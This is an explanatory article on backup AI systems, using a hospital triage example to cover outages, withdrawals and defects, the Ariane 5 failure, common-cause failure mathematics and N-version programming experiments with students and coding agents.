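# Backup AI systems: shared defects, the cost of a permanent twin, and the recording of capability gaps

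## What a backup AI system is and what it is meant to protect against

A backup AI system is a second means of doing a job that an organisation normally gives to an AI system, ready to take over if that system is lost. The idea comes from ordinary computing, where companies and public bodies have long kept spare data centres and duplicate servers. Backups matter for AI because many organisations now run important work on models rented from a few suppliers. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, cites a November 2024 UK survey in which around three quarters of financial firms already used AI. He argues that a firm can own an AI system that is accurate, fair and well documented and still have no rehearsed way to carry on without it.

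In a hospital emergency department, for example, a nurse enters a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and an AI triage assistant proposes an urgency level, which helps decide who sees a doctor first. Triage is a critical function, meaning a task whose loss or corruption would cause serious harm within a stated time. The definition includes corruption because wrong urgency levels can hurt patients as badly as missing ones. The EU's financial law on digital resilience, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), similarly counts the "discontinued, defective or failed performance" of a function, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The hospital's function is triage, and the assistant is its current way of doing it. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, makes a similar distinction when it explains that functions under DORA correspond to activities, services,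 processes or operations.

In contingency planning, the "stated time" is called the maximum tolerable downtime. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses this term and gives a ceiling of 12 hours for systems that support the US government's essential functions. An emergency department would need a much shorter limit. If it sets fifteen minutes, the backup must start in less than that, because the guide also counts the time needed to work through the backlog. If nurses need five minutes to sort the patients who arrived during the outage, the backup has ten minutes to start.

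### Primary, backup, replica, twin

The primary is the AI system that normally performs the function. The backup is anything meant to take over when the primary is lost, and it need not be AI. *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency*, a paper on skills for health workers, describes a nurse manager who keeps a laminated power-status card beside an AI triage tablet. Green means the full model, amber means a lightweight version for intermittent power, and red means a paper protocol. Amber and red are degraded modes, which are planned ways to continue with less capability.

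A replica is another running copy of the same model. A twin is a second AI system kept permanently ready to do everything the primary system does. A hospital could build its twin from the same model on separate servers. A more ambitious twin would use another company's model, in the hope that whatever disables the primary system won't also disable the twin.

Contingency planners grade readiness as cold, warm or hot. The terms originally describe buildings. For NIST, a cold site has space, power and connections, a warm site has some or all of the computers as well, and a hot site has the full equipment plus the people to run it. CMS's *IS 0390 DR Key Concepts Definitions*, from the US agency that runs Medicare, adds that a hot site operates around the clock and can take over immediately. The scale carries over to the triage assistant fairly well:

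- Cold standby: the hospital has a contract with a second supplier and little else.
- Warm standby: engineers have connected the second model to the patient records, but someone must still load the current settings and test it before nurses rely on it.
- Hot standby: the second model is running, has passed tests on the hospital's own cases and receives the same patient data as the primary. Staff only have to switch over.

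A twin is by definition on hot standby. NIST also lists a mirrored site, which is identical to the primary site in all technical respects and copies its data in real time. It is the most expensive option and provides virtually 100 percent availability. An identical site protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against a design fault, because both sites would have it.

### Outage, withdrawal and defect

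In an outage, the system stops responding. Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, had one on 2 June 2026. According to *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026), a notice on Anthropic's status page, engineers were investigating at 06:04 UTC and had identified the issue by 06:39. The outage affected the Claude website, the developer console, the coding tool Claude Code and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. The fix did not come until 10:42, and the incident ended at 11:49, after 5 hours 44 minutes, according to *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), a copy of the timeline published by the monitoring service Pingoru.

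Outlook Business' *Claude Suffers Global Outage, Anthropic Works To Restore Services* reported that Anthropic had confirmed a partial outage, so some requests presumably still got through. The incident lasted about 23 times the imagined hospital's fifteen-minute limit but would have met the 12-hour federal limit. Discussing the incident, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) wrote that when a model provider goes down, support bots that sort customers' requests stop responding and data pipelines that need a language model to interpret text stop running.

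A second model from the same company may not be much help as a backup. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that all of the company's Sonnet and Opus models, which are separate lines within the Claude family, reached an error rate of around 10% during the same 37 minutes on 16 June. A hospital using a Sonnet model as the backup for an Opus model would have had errors from both at the same time, although at that rate most requests succeed and a retry will often work.

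Outages can also start inside the hospital. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* studied an AI tool that read children's X-rays in an emergency department. The tool was unavailable on about 16 study days because of failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems, not faults in the AI software. A twin from another maker on the same server and behind the same firewall would have been unavailable too.

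In a withdrawal, the organisation can no longer use a system that may still work. A supplier can retire a model, a government can forbid it, or the hospital can suspend it. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 is a recent case. Extra replicas don't help, because the withdrawal applies to every copy of the model. An outage is usually over in hours, but a withdrawal can last for weeks or be permanent. A stopgap that tired staff can manage for one morning may not be sustainable for a month.

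A defective system keeps responding but gives wrong answers. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* gives the example of an embryo-scoring model that learned from patients aged 28 to 38 and may do worse for patients over 40, with nothing on the screen to indicate this. Shelby calls the gradual form silent degradation. Answers still arrive on time and in the right format but become less correct, and monitoring designed to catch downtime doesn't detect the problem. An outage makes the need to switch obvious, but a defective primary stays in use until somebody notices the defect, and until then even an excellent backup gives no protection.

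An AI system is often withdrawn as soon as a defect is found. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that clinics decide beforehand what will make them pause a tool, such as a serious error attributable to the system or an error rate above a set threshold. This seems sensible, though the evidence it reviews includes no test of whether such measures reduce harm.

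### Ariane 5 flight 501

A defect shared by a primary system and its backup can disable both, as happened on the first flight of Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, on 4 June 1996. The rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds into the flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the failure of its two inertial reference systems, which measure a launcher's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on hot standby, and the on-board computer would switch to the second if the first failed.

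The sequence ran as follows:

1. A software module that aligned the units before lift-off kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4, the previous launcher, had needed this so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need it.
2. The module calculated a number related to horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity considerably faster than Ariane 4 in early flight, so the number grew far larger than the engineers expected.
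3. The software tried to convert this number from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The conversion had no protection against a larger value, and it produced an error.
4. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error.

Both units stopped about 36.7 seconds after H0, the reference time of the launch. The backup stopped first, in the 72-millisecond data cycle before the one in which the active unit stopped, so the on-board computer had nothing to switch to. It treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position. The launcher began to break up at about 39 seconds.

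On Ariane 5 flight 501, hot standby did not help because the second unit was running the same code on the same movements at the same moment as the first. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit with a cracked component and switching to an intact copy is rational, but on this flight the same rule caused "the switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment".

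The engineers had identified seven variables that could trigger such an error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody tested the units against Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full flight simulations used software in place of the units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The follow-up measures listed in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* include a review of how the launcher manages double failures.

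### One bad case or a reason to withdraw both

Suppose a man having a heart attack comes into the emergency department with jaw pain and nausea. The AI triage assistant and its backup from another company both rate him as non-urgent. This is a coincident failure, in which the primary and backup are both wrong on the same case. It may not indicate a shared defect. Perhaps the nurse mistyped his blood pressure, or most doctors would have missed the heart attack too. The hospital corrects the rating, logs the case and keeps both systems.

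A shared defect is a lasting fault in both systems, whether or not it has caused an error yet. Suppose the hospital now runs the records of two hundred past heart attacks without chest pain through both systems, and both repeatedly underrate them. The hospital then has reason to withdraw both, and if it does, it loses the twin along with the primary.

A shared defect can exist for years without causing both systems to fail at once. Both of Ariane 5's inertial units had the fault before launch. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well because the earlier launcher's trajectory did not push the number past the limit. For the hospital, a clean record on last year's patients is therefore only weak evidence about a new group of patients, and the hospital needs to estimate separately the probability that both systems fail together.

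### What each kind of backup covers

| Backup | Outage | Withdrawal | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Yes, on separate equipment | No | No |
| Model from another maker | Yes, unless both rely on the same host or network | Usually, unless the reason applies to both | Only if it lacks the same defect |
| Simpler program | Yes, for part of the function | Yes, for part of the function | Often, for part of the function |
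| Trained staff | Yes, but more slowly | Yes, if they can keep it up | Yes, once someone notices |

Thoughtworks suggests running the same model through a different host, which avoids the extra tests that a second model requires. This is a replica in the table's terms, so it helps only with outages. A lightweight model like the one on the nurse manager's card is harder to classify. If its makers compressed it from the full model, it probably has many of the same defects and belongs nearer the first row of the table than the third.

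The last row is easy to overstate. Shelby insists that a fallback that exists on paper but without resources is not a control. Staff count as a backup only if enough of them are on shift, still know how to triage without the assistant, and practise it often enough. A hospital that has cut its triage nurses because the assistant works so well may no longer have this backup.

### The argument for a twin

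The case for keeping a twin rests on four premises:

1. The primary will at times be lost.
2. The same cause will not take or corrupt the backup.
3. The backup can do the function well enough.
4. The backup costs less than the loss it prevents.

None of these has to hold without exception. A twin that rescues the hospital in most emergencies could still be worth having.

The first premise is the easiest to accept after June 2026, at least for outages, but the second is much less secure. A common cause is a single event or condition that disables several systems at once. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that no amount of redundancy can bring the probability of total failure below the probability of a common cause. He says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and he recommends diverse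 components with different technologies and manufacturers. Applying that advice to AI assumes that models from different manufacturers have different faults.

The third premise concerns substitutability, the extent to which another system can perform the function to the required standard within the required time. Shelby sorts AI dependencies into three classes. Some are substitutable, because another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and time. Others are degradable, because the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI path. The rest are irreducible, because the service has no workable fallback and would be lost without the AI. For a hospital, the class depends on its own patients, staff and time limit, so the hospital cannot determine it from a supplier's brochure.

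On the fourth premise, NIST weighs the cost of disruption against the cost of recovery. The longer a disruption lasts, the more it costs, and the faster an organisation wants to recover, the more it must spend beforehand. The best balance is where the two cost curves cross, which differs for every organisation. A permanent twin is one of the expensive options. It might be justified if an organisation can tolerate only fifteen minutes of downtime, but probably not if it can tolerate three days. Whether a twin is worth the money also depends on the second premise, because a twin that fails along with the primary prevents no loss.

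## When two systems fail independently, and the arithmetic when they do not

Two systems fail independently if learning that one is wrong on a case does not change the probability that the other is wrong on it. The probability that both are wrong is then the product of their separate error probabilities. Suppose the hospital's triage assistant and its backup each give the wrong urgency level to 2% of patients. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, of patients. Among 10,000 patients, each system would misjudge 200, but both would misjudge only 4. The 0.04% is the joint failure rate, the share of cases on which every system in a group is wrong.

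Multiplying the systems' failure rates can save a lot of testing, but it is valid only if the systems fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a system must get through about 4,600 cases without a failure before its owner can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one in 1,000. A system that fails on exactly one in 1,000 has only a 1% chance of lasting that long. Showing a rate of one in a million in the same way would take about 4.6 million cases. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, explain that three independent systems that each fail on one case in 100 would all fail together on one in a million, and that a few hundred test cases per system would be enough to support the claim.

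### The common-cause floor

Jones's point that redundancy cannot push total failure below the probability of a common cause follows from a short calculation. Let Q be the probability that one system fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from common causes. Engineers call β the beta factor, or the common-cause fraction. Common causes contribute βQ to the probability of total failure, however many systems there are. Each system's other failures have probability (1 − β)Q, and if these are independent they all coincide with probability ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ for n systems. Adding the two parts gives a good approximation when failures are rare:

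total failure ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

With Q at 2% and β at one tenth, the fraction that Jones calls typical, the floor βQ is 0.2%.

| Number of systems | Total failure if independent | Total failure if β is one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 0.000016% | 0.20% |

Both systems are almost six times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. A third system removes most of the remaining risk above the floor, and a fourth makes no visible difference. Jones similarly concludes that adding identical units beyond two or three usually adds little reliability.

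One tenth is an engineer's rule of thumb, and there is little reason to expect AI systems to follow it. A replica has the same defects as the primary, so its β for defects is probably close to 1. Replicas can still do better against faults that depend on the computer's state. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, in which a second copy of the same software survived 82% of software-caused failures. The two machines were rarely in exactly the same state, and many of the faults appeared only in particular states.

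The hospital therefore needs a separate β for each way the primary can fail. Two models from different makers on the same cloud host could have a high β for outages and a much lower one for wrong answers.

### Why separately built systems still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that two systems do not generally fail independently, even if their developers never speak to each other and the systems have no parts in common. They illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Although neither coin affects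 the other, a tail on the first makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, and therefore that the second lands tails too.

Patients vary in the same way, because some are harder to triage than others. Eckhardt and Lee imagine the whole population of systems that developers might have built for a task. The difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), is the proportion of this population that would get x wrong. Building one system is like drawing from the population at random, and two isolated teams make two independent draws. The joint failure rate then follows in three steps:

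1. On a particular case x, the first system is wrong with probability θ(x) and so is the second. Since the draws are independent, both are wrong with probability θ(x)².
2. Over all the cases that the systems will meet, the joint failure rate is the average of θ².
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So the average of θ² equals the square of the average plus the variance.

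This gives the Eckhardt–Lee result:

joint failure rate = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure for independent failures. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult, which is implausible for almost any real task.

Suppose that 95% of the hospital's patients are routine, with θ = 0.5%, and 5% are hard, with θ = 30.5%. The mean is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30.5% = 2%, so each system is still wrong on 2% of patients. The average of θ² is 0.95 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.305² = 0.004675, so both systems are wrong about the same patient in about 0.47% of cases, nearly 12 times the 0.04% expected if they failed independently. Among 10,000 patients, that is about 47 people instead of 4, and almost all of them are hard cases.

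The hospital may care more about how often the backup fails when the primary has failed. Dividing the joint failure rate by the mean gives mean θ + (variance of θ ÷ mean θ), which here is about 23%. The reason is the same as with the coins. Hard cases are only 5% of patients but account for about 76% of the primary's errors, so an error by the primary is strong evidence that the patient is a hard case. The backup still helps, since it is right on about 77% of the patients whom the primary gets wrong, but this is much less than the 98% that independence would imply.

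Systems with low error rates can still fail together much more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the variance of difficulty, not its average, measures the departure from independence. If every patient had θ = 30%, both systems would be poor, but they would fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible cases and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails only 0.58% of the time, but two fail together 0.37% of the time, so the backup fails on almost two thirds of the primary's failures.

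Adding more systems also helps less than independence would suggest. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of difficulty in which a program fails twice in 10,000 cases on average. To bring the failure rate below one in a billion, a majority vote needed seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

### What the result leaves open

The Eckhardt–Lee figure is an average over all the pairs that developers might have built, but the hospital has only one of those pairs. If each of its systems is wrong on 2% of patients, their joint failure rate could be anything from zero, if they never err on the same patient, to 2%, if they always do. Salako and Strigini write that one can say very little in advance about a specific pair. The average is still a useful warning, and Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with separately written programs found the same positive dependence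 on average.

The hospital can't estimate θ and apply the formula either, because it would need many independently built systems to learn what proportion fail on each case. In practice, it can measure how often its actual pair fails together. By the same reasoning that gives 4,600 cases for one in 1,000, it would need about 11,500 cases with no coincident failures to be 99% confident that the joint failure rate is no higher than 0.04%. Refuting independence takes far fewer cases. If the true rate is 0.47%, the first 1,000 cases should contain four or five coincident failures, whereas independence predicts fewer than one.

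These cases must resemble the patients who will arrive. Suppose hard cases rise from 5% to 10% of patients during a bad flu season. Each system's error rate rises from 2% to 3.5%, and the joint failure rate doubles to about 0.93%, even though neither system has changed. A test on last summer's patients would not have shown this increase.

Eckhardt and Lee also assume that the teams work in isolation, though their argument allows for some things the teams have in common. If both teams learned from the same textbook and it neglects heart attacks without chest pain, those patients have a high θ. Salako and Strigini extend the theory to chance events that reach both teams during development, such as the hospital sending both suppliers a mistaken clarification of its triage rules. After such an event, the systems' failures are not independent even on a given case, and the joint failure rate for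 that case gains an extra term, the covariance between the event's effects on the two systems.

More isolation is not always better, because a correct clarification could make both systems more accurate. Suppose it reduces each system's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the backup now fails on 5% of the primary's failures. The errors are positively correlated, but both systems are wrong on only 0.025% of patients, compared with 0.04% for two independent systems with 2% error rates. Salako and Strigini therefore treat isolation as a trade-off between improving each system and making their failures less dependent.

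### When joint failure can be lower than independence predicts

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams use the same development process, so each case is equally difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let teams use different methods, which may find different cases hard. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has difficulty θB, then for two isolated teams:

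joint failure rate = (mean θA × mean θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easier than average for the other, which makes the joint failure rate lower than it would be if the systems failed independently.

With the same numbers as before, the joint failure rate is lower if the patients who are hard for one method are easy for the other. For example, heart attacks without chest pain might be hard for A and confused elderly patients hard for B, with each group making up 5% of patients and the remaining 90% easy for both. The rate at which both systems give a wrong rating is then 0.9 × 0.005² + 2 × 0.05 × 0.305 × 0.005, or about 0.018%, which is less than half the independent figure of 0.04%.

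This result holds only if very few patients are hard for both methods. Each percentage point of such patients adds 0.09 percentage points to the joint failure rate. The advantage over independence disappears once 0.25% of patients are hard for both, which is one in twenty of the patients who are hard for A. If half of A's hard cases are also hard for B, the joint failure rate is about 0.24%, or six times the independent figure.

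To do better than independence, the hospital needs two methods that are weak on almost entirely different patients, not just methods that look different, and it needs few patients who are hard for both. Salako and Strigini add that the rate of joint failure is zero only if, on every case, at least one of the methods never produces a system that fails. A patient whose blood pressure the nurse has mistyped is probably hard for any system that relies on the reading, so a rate of zero seems out of reach for triage.

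A more modest claim about design diversity, the practice of building systems for one task in different ways so that they will not fail together, is much safer. A mixed pair, with one system built by method A and the other by method B, fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. This is because the square of θA − θB is never negative, so the average of θA × θB can't exceed the mean of the average of θA² and the average of θB². If the methods are about equally good, mixing them doesn't reduce expected reliability and may improve it a lot. If B is far worse than A, two systems built with method A may still be the better choice.

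### Why pairwise figures do not settle the matter for three or more systems

People often summarise how strongly two systems' errors go together with a pairwise error correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If both systems have the same error rate p, the correlation is:

(joint failure rate − p²) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

For two systems, the correlation and the error rate together determine the joint failure rate. A correlation that seems low can still raise that rate substantially. In the example with 5% hard cases, a correlation of about 0.22 corresponds to nearly 12 times the joint failures that independence predicts.

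For three or more systems the correlations don't determine the joint failure rate at all. Suppose A and B are independent and each is wrong half the time. There are four equally likely outcomes for A and B, and a third system C could relate to them in different ways:

| A | B | C, if wrong exactly when A and B agree | C, if wrong exactly when A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
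| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

In both versions C is wrong half the time. A and C are both wrong in one of the four rows, and so are B and C. Every pair therefore has a joint failure rate of 1/4 and a correlation of zero, just as if C were independent of A and B. But the probability that all three are wrong is 1/8 if C is independent, 1/4 if C is wrong when A and B agree, and 0 if C is wrong when they differ. The pairwise figures alone cannot distinguish these three cases.

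Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the cases with joint failure rates of 1/4 and 0 to prove that, for language models, pairwise failure rates do not determine how often all the systems fail together, and notes that the underlying mathematics is classical. The result also holds at error rates below one half. If three triage systems are each wrong on 2% of patients and every pair is wrong together on 0.2%, all three could be wrong together on anything from 0 to 0.2% of patients. For a hospital that sees 10,000 patients, that is between 0 and 20 people.

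In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee raised a related doubt about whether a single correlation coefficient could capture the probability that programs fail together, since that probability probably varies from input to input. An organisation that keeps two backups should therefore count the cases on which all three systems are wrong, instead of calculating that number from pairwise comparisons.

### The common-shock model

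One simple way for many systems to fail together is for some cases to defeat all of them. In the common-shock model, a shock occurs with probability s on each case and makes every system wrong. Without a shock, each system errs independently with probability e. For n systems:

joint failure rate = s + (1 − s)eⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but s stays the same. This is nearly the same as the beta-factor calculation, with s in place of βQ. For the triage systems, a shock might be the wrong patient's record. Every system reads the same record, so a fifth system would help no more than a second.

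The common-shock model and the Eckhardt–Lee model can agree perfectly on pairs and disagree badly on larger groups. If s is about 0.44% and e is about 1.56%, each system is wrong on 2% of patients and two systems are both wrong on 0.47%, exactly as in the earlier example with 5% hard cases. The expected numbers of patients, out of 10,000, whom every system gets wrong are:

| Number of systems | Patients differ in difficulty | Common shock |
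|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 47 | 47 |
| 3 | 14 | 44 |
| 5 | 1 | 44 |

If patients differ only in difficulty, extra systems are well worth considering, because each one fails only 30.5% of the time even on a hard case. If shocks are the problem, the hospital would do better to spend the money on checking that records belong to the right patient. It can't tell which situation it is in by comparing its primary with one backup. Chen thinks shocks matter in practice. On one set of maths problems, Chen found that 67 language models all got the same problem wrong about two and a half times as often as a standard calculation from pairwise figures predicts.

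Shocks also undermine majority votes. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated how often the majority of nine AI voters is wrong when each voter is wrong 20% of the time. With independent errors, the majority is wrong in only 1.96% of cases. They then added a milder kind of shock, such as a misleading document that all the voters read. This shock occurs in 10% of cases and raises each voter's error rate to 80%, which increases the majority's overall error rate to 11.57%.

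When they raised the error rate during a shock to 90%, even unanimous verdicts were wrong 24% of the time. These results are calculated from invented numbers, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating agreement as proof. If the hospital's primary and backup systems give a patient the same rating, the rating may be right, or both systems may have used the same bad record.

### Erring on the same case and having the same defect

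The joint failure rate measures coincident failures. It does not show whether the backup has the defect for which the hospital withdrew its primary.

Suppose the triage assistant's defect with heart attacks without chest pain affects 20 of every 10,000 patients. As in the earlier example, each system is wrong on 200 patients and both are wrong on 47. The backup might underrate all 20 heart attack patients, who would then be among the 47, or it might rate all 20 correctly, and the 47 would be other patients. Its overall error rate and its joint failure rate with the primary are the same either way. The 23% figure is an average over every kind of mistake the primary makes, so it doesn't show whether the backup shares the particular defect the hospital is now worried about.

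Littlewood and colleagues treat a fault as the set of cases a system would get right if developers fixed the fault. The hospital then needs to find out what share of the cases in the primary's fault set the backup also gets wrong. A random sample of patients would work poorly for this, since 1,000 patients would include only about two relevant heart attacks.

The test on two hundred past heart attacks without chest pain is much more informative. If the backup rates all of them correctly, the hospital can be 99% confident that the backup underrates fewer than about 2.3% of such patients, provided the records are typical. If it underrates three of the first ten, the hospital learns early that the backup has the defect. Staff should also test it on records of similar patients, such as those whose only symptom was breathlessness, because the defect may extend beyond the cases already noticed.

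The cause of the defect is also worth investigating, because if the first supplier traces it to a faulty set of training records, the hospital can ask the second supplier whether its model learned from the same set. Finding that it did would be a strong warning, but finding that it did not would be only mildly reassuring, since isolated teams can make the same mistake on a hard case for different reasons.

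A hospital may withdraw the primary for reasons other than wrong answers on ordinary patients. If it suspends the primary because attackers can make it reveal patient records, someone has to try the same attack on the backup. If a government forbids the primary, the hospital's lawyers have to check whether the order also covers the backup.

An emergency department that can manage without triage support for only fifteen minutes can't collect and label two hundred heart attack records in that time. Unless it already has suitable records and a way to run them, it will have to choose between a backup that may have the same defect and nurses working without either system.

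## Experiments with separately written programs, 1986 to 2026

The theory predicts that separately built systems will often fail together, but not how often. Software engineers have measured this for forty years through N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other. All the programs run on the same input, and another program compares their outputs or takes the majority answer. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1977.

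Comparing two programs can only detect that they disagree, while a vote among three can overrule one that is wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two examples of comparison from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. A defect that makes the two programs disagree then causes an outage instead of a wrong output, which is better if the train can simply stop.

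In 1985, Avizienis stated the method's "fundamental conjecture" that "the independence of programming efforts will assure a low probability" of wrong decisions caused by faults in two or more versions producing similar errors at the same checkpoint. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, object that nobody can test this because "low probability" has no number attached. They tested a stricter claim, which some engineers used in their calculations, that the versions' failures are statistically independent.

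### The launch-interceptor experiment

In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 students each wrote the same program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The decision depends on fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results. Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if the program crashed or any result differed from that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

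The students got fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number at about 127 if failures were independent. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

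The statistical test compares the observed number of coincident failures with the number expected from the programs' individual failure rates if they failed independently. The difference, divided by the standard deviation, gives a score, z. A z above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the experiment gave 100.51.

In the published table of joint failures, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. As a backup for the Virginia program, the California program would have given no protection against wrong answers. The California program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

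### The mistakes that recurred

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program tended to be slips, such as using the wrong variable to look up a coordinate. The shared faults were subtler. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons to only six significant digits, so the two methods give different results in borderline cases.

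Four programs shared the cosine mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Another mistake involved three points in a straight line, which can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail.

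Programs could also fail together without having the same fault. In their later reply, Knight and Leveson write that many of the faults behind coincident failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. An organisation that looks only for identical bugs in its primary and backup will miss these faults.

Separately written programs can share failures because some parts of the task are harder than others. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may also contribute, by catching unusual mistakes and missing common misconceptions. If so, testing would make each program more reliable while making the remaining failures more alike across programs.

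### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment over several years. Avizienis called the development process "ad hoc" and the students who wrote the programs "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average seven times in 10,000, far less often than the programs in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They conceded that the comparison might be unfair because one of those experiments might have used deliberately difficult inputs.

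Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not be enough for such software, but said the 200 tests were only an entry check on programs the students had already tested. They also knew of no evidence that more testing removes shared faults in particular. Shimeall and Leveson had found in 1988 that even extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that cause correlated failures.

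The critics also said that their own later experiment, with six programs in six languages, had produced very few identical faults. But they counted faults in the code, not failures on the same input, and reported no test of independence. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

A NASA experiment is better evidence because it tested whether programs failed independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on 20 programs from four universities. Kelly was one of the researchers. According to Knight and Leveson, the team used a development method close to the critics' own and still found that failures were not independent.

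Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions failed at once, even if those two gave different wrong answers. In that case there may be no majority, and the system can detect that something is wrong. They replied that a system that produces no output when someone needs it has also failed. This is true of an aircraft in flight, but much less so of a railway, which can stop its trains by turning the signals red.

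Knight and Leveson insist that they concluded only that independence did not hold for this particular problem. They had not tested whether redundancy ever helps, and they did not say that nobody should use it. They warned against relying on it in crucial systems if the reliability calculation assumes independence. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify that assumption at the extreme reliability such systems need.

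### The experiment repeated with coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it write, run and correct programs. Agents can write extra versions with little human work, so researchers no longer need 27 students to write them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. They asked each of 23 models to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

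Every agent received the original specification, fifteen examples and the function for comparing numbers. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers in the 200-case entrance test. The other 48 ran on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven of these programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Ron and colleagues then looked at every pair among the 21 versions that had failed at least once, and counted how many pairs failed on exactly the same inputs:

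| Pair of versions | Number of pairs | Pairs with identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Using a different agent system, which here usually means a model from a different company, barely reduced the overlap, and using a different programming language was no more effective.

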